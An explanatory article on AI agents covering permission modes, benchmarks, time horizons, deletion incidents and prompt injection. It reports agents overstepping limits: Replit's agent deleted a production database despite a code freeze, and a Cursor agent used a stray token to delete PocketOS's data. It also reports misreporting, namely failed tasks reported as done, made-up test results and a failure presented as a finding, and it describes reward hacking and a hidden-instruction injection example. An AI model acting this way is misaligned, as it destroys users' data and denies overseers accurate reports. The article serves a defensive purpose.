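Some tasks are much harder for a model when it has to work through a screen. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in one of ten attempts, or three of ten with more detailed instructions. GPT‑4o, on which OpenAI built Operator, had succeeded 86% of the time in an earlier version of the test that did not use a screen. In another test, Operator reached the right web page in all ten attempts but never correctly copied the first 60 letters of a genetic sequence from it. These are small samples from January 2025, and newer models read and click more accurately.

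Developers now combine these methods. OpenAI's browser tools can give a model the text of a page and a list of labeled controls, so it can choose a control such as "Create badge" by name instead of guessing its coordinates. For GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write code that moves the mouse and presses the keys, because one program can perform several actions and respond to what happens between them.

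### What replaced Operator and ChatGPT agent

Operator could only control a screen, while its successor, ChatGPT agent, could act in all three ways. At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal's internet access mainly to downloading images and certain datasets. It also turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations in agent mode, so that a malicious web page could not trick the agent into revealing its contents.

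Both products are gone. OpenAI has closed Operator's website, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, although the same page later describes the old agent as still available. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* cites a report by The Information that the number of paying subscribers using the agent each week fell from four million to less than one million within months. Many people did not know what the agent was for, and it had problems with speed, reliability and security.

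ChatGPT Work kept the combination of methods. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late 2026, describes a browser that runs on a separate computer and keeps working after the user's computer is off. It starts without the user's cookies or saved passwords. When a site requires a login, the user types the password into a secure form, and the model does not receive it. When a connected app can do the task directly, ChatGPT may use it instead of the browser, and OpenAI recommends using the app in such cases.

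According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT's desktop app also lets it operate desktop programs that the user has approved and work in the user's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. The user doesn't have to log in again, but the agent gains access to those accounts.

### Keeping a long task going

If the consultant had 400 receipts instead of four, and each took about 1,500 tokens, the images alone would come to 600,000 tokens. That is too much for many context windows, and the history of tool calls would add more.

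One solution is for the model to keep notes in a file, such as a list of the receipts it has already entered, and reread them when it needs them. The file stays on the disk whatever happens to the context. But later steps depend on the file's accuracy. If the model writes "receipt 212 entered" before the expense system replies with an error, it may never return to that receipt.

Compaction shortens the history. In early versions of Codex, the user had to start it with a command, but Codex now compacts automatically when the history passes a set length. The shortened history includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of what came before. The user can't read this item, so they can't check what it leaves out.

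Compacting the history could remove the consultant's instruction not to submit the report. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, about this danger. In one Claude Code setting, a second model checks proposed actions against limits the user has stated, such as "don't push" (don't upload changes to a shared copy of the code). This model rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit is lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends using a deny rule instead, which is stored outside the conversation and blocks an action every time.

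Sub-agents divide the work among several context windows. The main agent makes a tool call that describes part of the task, and software starts another loop with that description and a fresh history. When this sub-agent finishes, only its report goes back to the main agent. Ten sub-agents could each read 40 receipts, or 60,000 tokens, and return a list of 1,000 tokens. The main agent would take in 10,000 tokens instead of 600,000.

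The sub-agents may miss connections between their parts of the task. If the dinner bill went to one sub-agent and the card slip to another, neither would have both. The main agent could notice two meals for €46.20 on the same evening, but only if both reports included the date and the restaurant. Developers can also give different jobs to different models. Anthropic describes a design in which a model with stronger reasoning plans the task and a faster one carries out the clicks.

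### Who chooses the steps and who approves them

An agent's autonomy depends on who chooses its steps and who approves them. At the low end, a developer's software lists every permitted action and the model only picks one, as in a help desk program that can send a message to billing, technical support or a person. With more autonomy, the agent chooses its own steps but a person approves each one. A second model may approve them instead, or the agent may act without approval.

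Working time is a poor measure of an agent's autonomy. An agent that works all day but waits for approval before every change has less autonomy than one that deletes a folder in a second without asking. One product can work at several levels of autonomy. The AI Agent Index rated ChatGPT agent from level 2 to level 4 because the user could take over the browser, the agent could ask for guidance, and in some cases it could continue if the user did not answer.

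Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six settings for Claude Code, which range from asking before most actions to asking before almost none.

| Setting | What Claude can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the working folder |
| Plan | Read and explore, but not edit the project until the user approves a plan |
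| Auto | Nearly everything, after a second model has checked the riskier actions |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance, plus reading; software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no check by a second model |

Manual mode gives the user the most control but interrupts often. Even the small Lisbon report would have prompted at least six approval requests, one for each attempt to change something in the expense system. As of late 2026, recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code usually start in auto mode when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Another model therefore approves most commands unless the user or their organization changes the setting.

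In auto mode, the user's own rules apply first. Claude Code can normally read files, and edit those in the working folder, without a further check. Most other actions go to the second model, the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to an outside address, destroying files that existed before the session, and disabling a test that guards a security feature. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

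The user can approve a blocked action in the conversation, but the approval must be specific. For example, to permit a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared copy of the code, the user must name the branch (the line of development) to overwrite, not just say "you can force-push".

When Claude Code runs the classifier itself, it leaves out the results of tool calls, so that instructions hidden in a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. The classifier therefore lacks some information it needs to judge actions. For example, if a command deletes a folder whose name came from an earlier result, the classifier can't identify the folder, so it blocks the command until Claude writes out the full path or the user names it. Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace human review of sensitive work.

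Claude Code can also run unattended from a script. Unless the developer chooses another setting, it starts in Manual mode and refuses any action that would need a person's approval. To let it finish without supervision, the developer can approve particular tools in advance, use auto mode or bypass permissions. If auto mode repeatedly blocks actions, there is no one to ask for approval, so those actions don't run and Claude continues with the rest of the task.

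Bypassing permissions removes nearly every check on whether an action should happen, so the sandbox has to limit any damage. Anthropic recommends this setting only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, where the model can mistakenly delete only the files someone put there.

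## How much work agents finish unattended

An agent that works alone has to get many steps right in a row. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. Small improvements per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible. At 99% per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, a task of about 690.

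Real agents differ from this model because they can notice a mistake and repair it, as the agent in Lisbon did when the expense system rejected the category "Taxi". Their errors also aren't independent. An agent may get every receipt right or every receipt wrong, depending on whether it understands the company's travel policy. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps therefore can't predict how long a task an agent will finish, so researchers have to measure it.

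### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 software tasks that METR used until this autumn. Typically, about four engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful engineers' times. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it used an expert's estimate instead.

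Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* the time a person needs. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so

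*t*₅₀ = 2^(*α* ÷ *β*)

At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, which gives *t*₈₀ = 2^((*α* − ln 4) ÷ *β*).

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the model could do most of the tasks and few of them were very long. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report from May estimated that the best public models of February and March had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% (5 to 61 hours) and about 1.5 hours at 80% (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes).

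If one curve produced both of those figures, *β* would be about 0.46, and the agent would succeed at 93% of 15-minute tasks, 72% of three-hour tasks and 39% of 24-hour tasks. In the model with independent steps, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but here it is an eighth. The agent fails at some short tasks and finishes some very long ones, so length alone evidently doesn't determine whether it succeeds.

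A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people timed for METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* were new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code might need much less than 12 hours.

Critics have questioned both the statistics and the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. METR (2026) acknowledges that its curve has too few parameters to fit its two ends separately, so an agent that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon.

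The human timings are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which Cotra puts at slightly more than six months for 2019 through 2025, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

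*How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of these were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do. METR added more tasks in January 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR accepts that horizons differ greatly between fields, but says it found similar exponential trends in other fields, with longer or shorter horizons.

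The most serious objection is that real work is messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. One extrapolation put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. By Naam's ratios, the corresponding figure was about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. However, the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from scores on a different index, not measured by METR. It is about 133 times OpenAI's figure, while the 1.5 hours that METR measured in the spring is about eight times as long. Even that is a large gap, particularly because OpenAI's models were newer.

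METR largely agrees that real work is messier than its tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. It found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

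### Succeeding every time

A 50% horizon can mean that an agent succeeds on half its attempts at every task, or that it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the others. METR found a mixture of the two. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Someone who wants to leave an agent unattended needs to know whether its mistakes are predictable. Suppose two agents each file 90% of expense reports correctly. One makes its mistakes at random. The other always succeeds with domestic trips and always fails with foreign ones, which make up a tenth of the total. The second agent's owner can leave it the domestic reports and file the foreign ones by hand, but the first agent's owner has to check every report.

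A measure called pass^k separates the two. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* tries at the same task, averaged over the tasks. With eight tries, the first agent scores 43% (0.9 to the power of 8) and the second still scores 90%. Kelly and colleagues used the same idea when they required 16 right answers out of 16.

Developers also report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. This measure suits a programmer who can generate five solutions, run the tests and keep one that works. It is misleading for an agent that sends emails or pays bills overnight, because nobody is there to pick the successful attempt and the failed ones have already taken effect.

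Even a strong agent can solve noticeably fewer tasks every time than it solves at least once. In *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on 21 programming tasks and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. If each task was run three times, the unsolved task accounts for three of the five failures and the other two fell on one or two tasks, so the agent solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. Its score would then be 95% for at least one success, 92% for a single try, and 86% or 90% for success on all three.

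Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes an analysis of tasks that span several business apps. Agents reported failed tasks as done in 72% of failures for Anthropic's Opus model, 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini. At these rates, an owner who read only the agents' reports would have missed most of the failures. Zapier sells automation software and designed the test, and newer models may report more accurately.

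### Working through a screen

METR's tasks are mostly about software, where agents can type commands and run tests. OSWorld, a benchmark from XLANG Lab, has agents operate ordinary desktop programs. When it came out, people completed about 72% of its tasks and the best model completed 12%, according to the abstract quoted by LLM Stats. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified.

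That score doesn't show that screen control is a solved problem, because the typical task takes a person only two minutes and rarely involves more than two programs. Two published scores also may not cover the same tasks, since eight of the 369 depend on Google Drive and XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page allows testers to leave them out.

The successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim much harder than the Lisbon report. The agent must follow a PDF guide, match receipts to bank charges, find the employee's details in an old report, and ask the user about an inconsistency. A new email arrives while it works and changes what it should claim. The test runs its own copies of email, banking and other services, because live websites change and may block automated visitors.

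Software checks the final result of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. The full score counts only tasks that pass every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. The last column shows the average cost per task divided by the share of tasks finished in full.

| Model | Finished in full | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
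| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |

These results also show that the errors are far from independent. Opus 4.8 passed all 27 checkpoints on one task in five. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have passed all 27 about once in 11 million attempts.

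GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take people over 163 minutes. The agents could usually click and type correctly, but they failed because they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes, which may explain why the ability to repair errors helped so little.

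XLANG Lab accepted a task only after two people had each completed it independently. This shows that the tasks are possible, but it doesn't give a human success rate like the original test's 72%. The new test has its own weaknesses. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, often after learning the software from tutorials, so some tasks may differ from what a professional would do. About 12% of the total score also depends on a language model's grading. Checkpoints can miss shortcuts too. For example, a program that checks only the stops on a route would accept driving directions when the user asked for walking directions.

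Newer models do better, though by how much depends on the scoring. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT‑6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives OpenAI's figure for Claude Opus 5 as 70.2%. These seem likely to be partial scores, in which case they continue a steady rise from 54.8%, and the share of tasks finished in full is probably much lower. If they are full scores, agents more than tripled their completion rate within months. The research group Epoch AI charts only the full score, which is the relevant one for someone who wants an agent to submit an expense claim and doesn't want to check the result.

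### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on the work its employees do. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, and a model's score was the share of those standards it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

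Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT‑6 Astra led with 65%. In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT‑6.2 Astra, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because models may meet the easier requirements and miss the hard ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) makes this point and reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every October result. In a pilot experiment, GPT‑6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A mistake like this makes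 the conclusion wrong even if every later step is correct.

Models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a problem when an agent checks its own work. One small group's tasks can't represent office work in general, but they do show progress. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

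Results on freelance projects are similar. The Remote Labor Index compares an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and counts the projects on which the agent's is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The choice of tasks can evidently affect the score more than the choice of model, since GPT‑5.5 scored 6.3% on this index but had matched or beaten professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons.

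### How long people let agents run

Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code between October 2025 and January 2026. The median turn, meaning the work Claude does between one user message and the next, lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Most turns changed little in length over that period, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

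New users let Claude act without approving each step themselves in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Both rates can rise together because someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing the next request, while someone who has turned approvals off has to watch the work and interrupt it.

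Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. As The Decoder reports, the company pointed to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours about half the time. But an agent working several times faster than a person might finish such a task in about an hour, not much longer than the longest turns. Users also have a good reason to keep turns short if the agent would fail half of these longer tasks. Approval habits have probably changed since January, now that Claude Code usually starts in auto mode.

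## Harmful actions that nobody asked for

An agent working alone can destroy things unrelated to its task, even when the request is reasonable and no attacker interferes.

The consultant's expense report could go wrong in this way for three reasons. The agent might misunderstand its surroundings and delete the Lisbon folder, mistaking the receipts for spare copies. It might go beyond its permission and submit the report before the consultant has approved the total. Or it might cheat by inventing a €12 taxi ride when the consultant asks it to make the report match a card statement that is €12 higher.

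### How 614 folder links led to 48,000 deletions

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The post has since disappeared. All the details come from the developer's account, and Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

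The project was software for analyzing historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding the "mirror", the test copy where Claude Code tried out its repairs.

The mirror contained 614 directory junctions that led to the live project. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk. If `mirror\prices` is a junction to `project\prices`, a program that opens either one gets the same files.

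Claude Code found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. A cleanup script typically works through a folder like this:

1. List everything in the folder.
2. Delete each file.
3. Go into each subfolder and start again from step 1.

In step 3, a safe script checks whether the subfolder is a link and, if it is, removes the link without going inside. According to the developer's analysis, Claude Code's script went inside. A script that does this deletes the files in `project\prices` when it reaches `mirror\prices`.

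The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project. The script deleted about 540 files a second, so someone who stopped it after ten seconds could still have lost thousands. Claude Code told the developer to stop and read because "I broke something", but the script had already finished.

The model treated links as folders, a mistake a human programmer might also make. It could easily have avoided the damage by renaming the old mirror instead of deleting it, which leaves the links alone and takes one command to reverse. It could also have listed the files before deleting any. A list of 55,550 files would have been a clear warning, because the mirror held only about 7,300.

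The mistake did much more damage because the developer had no current copy of the project on another computer. The project used Git, a program that records earlier versions of files, but Git keeps this record in a folder inside the project, and the script reached that folder too. It deleted the stored contents and left the index, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. Most of the commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for not keeping a current backup.

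Claude Code also had write access to a live project that it only needed to read. On Windows, Claude Code's built-in sandbox works only with WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux.

Equally small slips have caused other deletions. Willison (2025) quoted a command with which Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but `~/` stands for the user's entire home folder. Another agent wiped 700 GB while testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Outside programming, a law professor lost a year of lecture notes along with a syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. News stories like these don't show how often such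 deletions happen.

### Two deleted company databases

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs apps for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. This happened during a code freeze, and Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page.

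The agent therefore acted against a clear instruction. Tom's Hardware reported that when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. A model writes such an explanation the way it writes everything else, by predicting likely text, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

The code freeze was a sentence in the agent's context, which Replit's software did not enforce. The backups worked, and Lemkin got the data back. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reported that the company then began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and built a mode in which the agent can plan but not change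 anything. According to Replit's documentation, a published app now uses one database and the editor another, so changes during development do not directly affect live data.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes an incident on Friday, 24 April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a rehearsal version of the system. It found a mismatch between login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS.

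To do this, the agent needed an API token, a long password that software sends with a request to show that it is authorized. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Railway's system accepted the token and, without asking for confirmation, took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

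The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token's access. Crane says PocketOS created the token only to add and remove web domains and received no warning that it could delete data. According to Crane, PocketOS could not have restricted it because every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that this token had access to the whole account, the broadest of several levels, and that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project.

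In both accounts, the token could delete the production volume. They differ on whether PocketOS could have chosen a weaker one, and each seems partly right. Railway had tokens that covered fewer projects, but as Abdelwahab describes them, neither the workspace token nor the project token is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. A token restricted to staging would still have kept the agent out of production. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

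They also differ on backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data, so both were deleted. Crane also wrote that after more than 30 hours Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* confirmed that Railway recovered the database and noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement.

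The agent made at least two errors. If its later account is right, it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, a misunderstanding like the one about the Windows links. It also looked for a credential that nobody had given it and used it for a deletion that nobody had requested, which would have been wrong even if the volume had contained only test data.

Crane says that both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules restricted destructive commands, and concludes that such instructions are advice to a model and cannot enforce anything. The Replit case supports this, since an explicit, repeated order also failed there.

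### Cheating to reach the goal

An agent cheats when it meets a goal as stated but defeats the goal's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to make software pass its tests can rewrite the tests so that anything passes, instead of fixing the software.

Cheating is harder to notice than a mass deletion, because the result looks like what the user asked for. The expense report with the invented taxi ride would match the card statement exactly, and to catch the cheating, the consultant would have to notice that the ride had no receipt.

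### False reports of success

An agent that fails at a task can do further damage by reporting that it succeeded. If the expense system rejects the taxi receipt and the agent writes "all receipts entered", the consultant has no reason to look for the missing €18.50. The failed entry and the false report need different fixes. A more capable agent would enter more receipts correctly, but even if an agent failed just as often, honest reports would let the consultant know which receipt to enter by hand.

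Zapier's figures on failed tasks that agents reported as done make it possible to estimate how far to trust the word "done". If *s* is the share of tasks an agent completes and *q* the share of its failures that it reports as done, and if it reports every success, then the share of its "done" reports that are false is

(1 − *s*) × *q* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*)

GPT-5.4 had a *q* of 0.84. If it completed half its tasks, 46% of its "done" reports would be false, compared with about 9% if it completed 90%. As agents improve, false reports become rarer even if agents are no more honest about their failures, but each one becomes harder to spot among the true ones.

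Replit's agent made up test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database. It also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database would not work, but Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback covered database changes. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the option. Either way, a user who believed the agent would have given up about 2,400 records that could still be recovered.

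The best check is to look at the system the agent was supposed to change. A program can compare the expense report with the list of receipts, and a test suite can send its results to the user without going through the agent. An agent that had rewritten the tests would still pass the second check, because the results would be genuine but would come from the altered tests.

### Asking the user first

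A confirmation protects the user only if the agent asks and the user pays attention. In a July 2025 test by OpenAI, ChatGPT agent asked the user before 91.0% of the actions that called for confirmation, close to the 90.8% and 92.1% of two versions of Operator. If errors were independent, an agent with a 91% rate would have only about a 15% chance of asking before every action in a task with 20 such actions (0.91 to the power of 20). OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as missing. The rate was higher for critical actions. The agent always asked before making payments or changing who could open a document, and it asked before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

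High recall is easy to achieve, since an agent that asks about everything scores 100%. The cost falls on the user. If one request in 200 is harmful, someone who approves them all without reading will be right 99.5% of the time. If *r* is recall and *d* the share of harmful requests that the user recognizes and refuses, the share of harmful actions that go ahead is

1 − *r* × *d*

At 91% recall, 18% of harmful actions go ahead if the user catches nine in ten harmful requests, and 73% go ahead if the user catches only three in ten. Raising recall to 100% for the inattentive user lowers the share only to 70%.

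The evidence that people approve by habit is mostly indirect. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval about twice as often as new users do. They may have grown tired of the requests or learned to trust the agent, and the figures do not measure how carefully people read the remaining requests. OpenAI evidently expected attention to lapse. It gave ChatGPT agent a "watch mode" that paused work on sensitive sites, such as email or bank accounts, whenever the user became inactive or moved away from the conversation. A direct test would be to slip a harmful request into a long run of ordinary ones and count how many people approve it.

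Even an attentive user can judge a request only by what it shows. In the mirror case, Claude Code's request might have read "run a script that deletes the old test copy", which was a sensible step in the developer's assigned job. Only someone who inspected the mirror would have seen the links. The PocketOS command contained the word "volumeDelete", which might have alarmed a careful reader, but it identified the volume by a string of letters and digits that didn't show it held production data.

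Crane wants services such as Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and many agents can read their user's email. A text message to a phone that the agent cannot access would be safer.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

Sandboxes, reversible actions and credentials with limited permissions still work when the model makes a mistake and nobody is paying attention. People often go without them, probably because they have to be set up before the task starts.

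A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the sandbox had let Claude Code change files only in the mirror, it would have protected the live project, as long as it checked each file's actual location and not just the name the script used for it. A sandbox that included the whole project would not have prevented the damage.

Making actions reversible lets people undo mistakes. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after they were deleted on its website, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted them immediately. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for the API. The delay helps only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at four on a Friday afternoon, the data is gone by four on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Many actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

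Narrow credentials limit an agent to what its task requires. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, where the user picks the projects an agent can reach, and tokens expire quickly and are not stored in a file on the user's computer. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the PocketOS agent did its damage by bypassing the tools Railway had designed for it. An agent that searches the disk can still find an old token with full access if one remains in a forgotten file.

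The table shows whether each measure would have prevented lasting damage in the three cases.

| Case | Confirmation | Sandbox | Reversible actions | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's deletion of 48,218 files | Probably not, because the script looked harmless | Yes, if it allowed changes only in the mirror | Yes, by renaming the mirror first | Yes, with read-only access to the live project |
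| Replit | Yes, if Lemkin had read the request | Yes, with a separate test database | Yes, and this is how Lemkin got the data back | Yes, with no right to change live data |
| PocketOS | Perhaps, if the request had mentioned production | Yes, if it hid the file with the token | Yes, within 48 hours under the new rule | Yes, with a token for staging only |

These measures do little to stop an agent from cheating on work it has permission to do. To prevent or detect such cheating, developers can store the tests where the agent can run them but not edit them, and withhold a second set. An agent that has fixed the software should pass both sets, while one that has written code to produce only the answers in the first set will probably fail the second.

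## Instructions hidden in documents, web pages and sound

An agent can also do damage by following an instruction that a stranger has planted in something it reads. Suppose the plumber's invoice contains an instruction to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address, written in white text on a white background. The user can't see it, but text-extraction software copies it into the model's context with the rest of the invoice. This attack is called prompt injection, and it succeeds if the model writes a tool call that forwards the emails.

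### Why a model can't reliably tell data from commands

Databases once had a similar problem. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can change the command by typing code in the database's language, SQL. Programmers call this SQL injection. The remedy is a parameterized query, in which the software sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so the text can't change what the command does.

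Language models have no such blank, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The user's request and the invoice enter the same context window as tokens, and the model uses all of them to predict the next one. Developers mark where each message or tool result begins, but the markers are tokens too. The model learns in training to take account of them, but nothing forces it to. Developers can't simply stop the invoice from influencing the output, because then the model could not read out the amount due.

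David C therefore doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection the way parameterized queries eliminated SQL injection in programs that used them. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. The sender of the invoice can't open the user's mailbox but can try to trick the agent, which has access to it.

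### What documents, sound and actions each add

Strangers can hide text in a document that a language model will read but the user may never see. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's screening software will approve it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers posted online contained hidden instructions telling AI systems to review them favorably, some in white text or tiny type. A reviewer who gave such a paper to a chatbot might have passed on a biased review without knowing why it was so positive. One of the researchers defended the hidden instructions as a trap for reviewers who leave their work to AI.

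Page images are a partial check on invisible text, because the model can compare the image with the extracted text. They don't help when the instruction is visible on a page that nobody reads closely, and images can also contain instructions.

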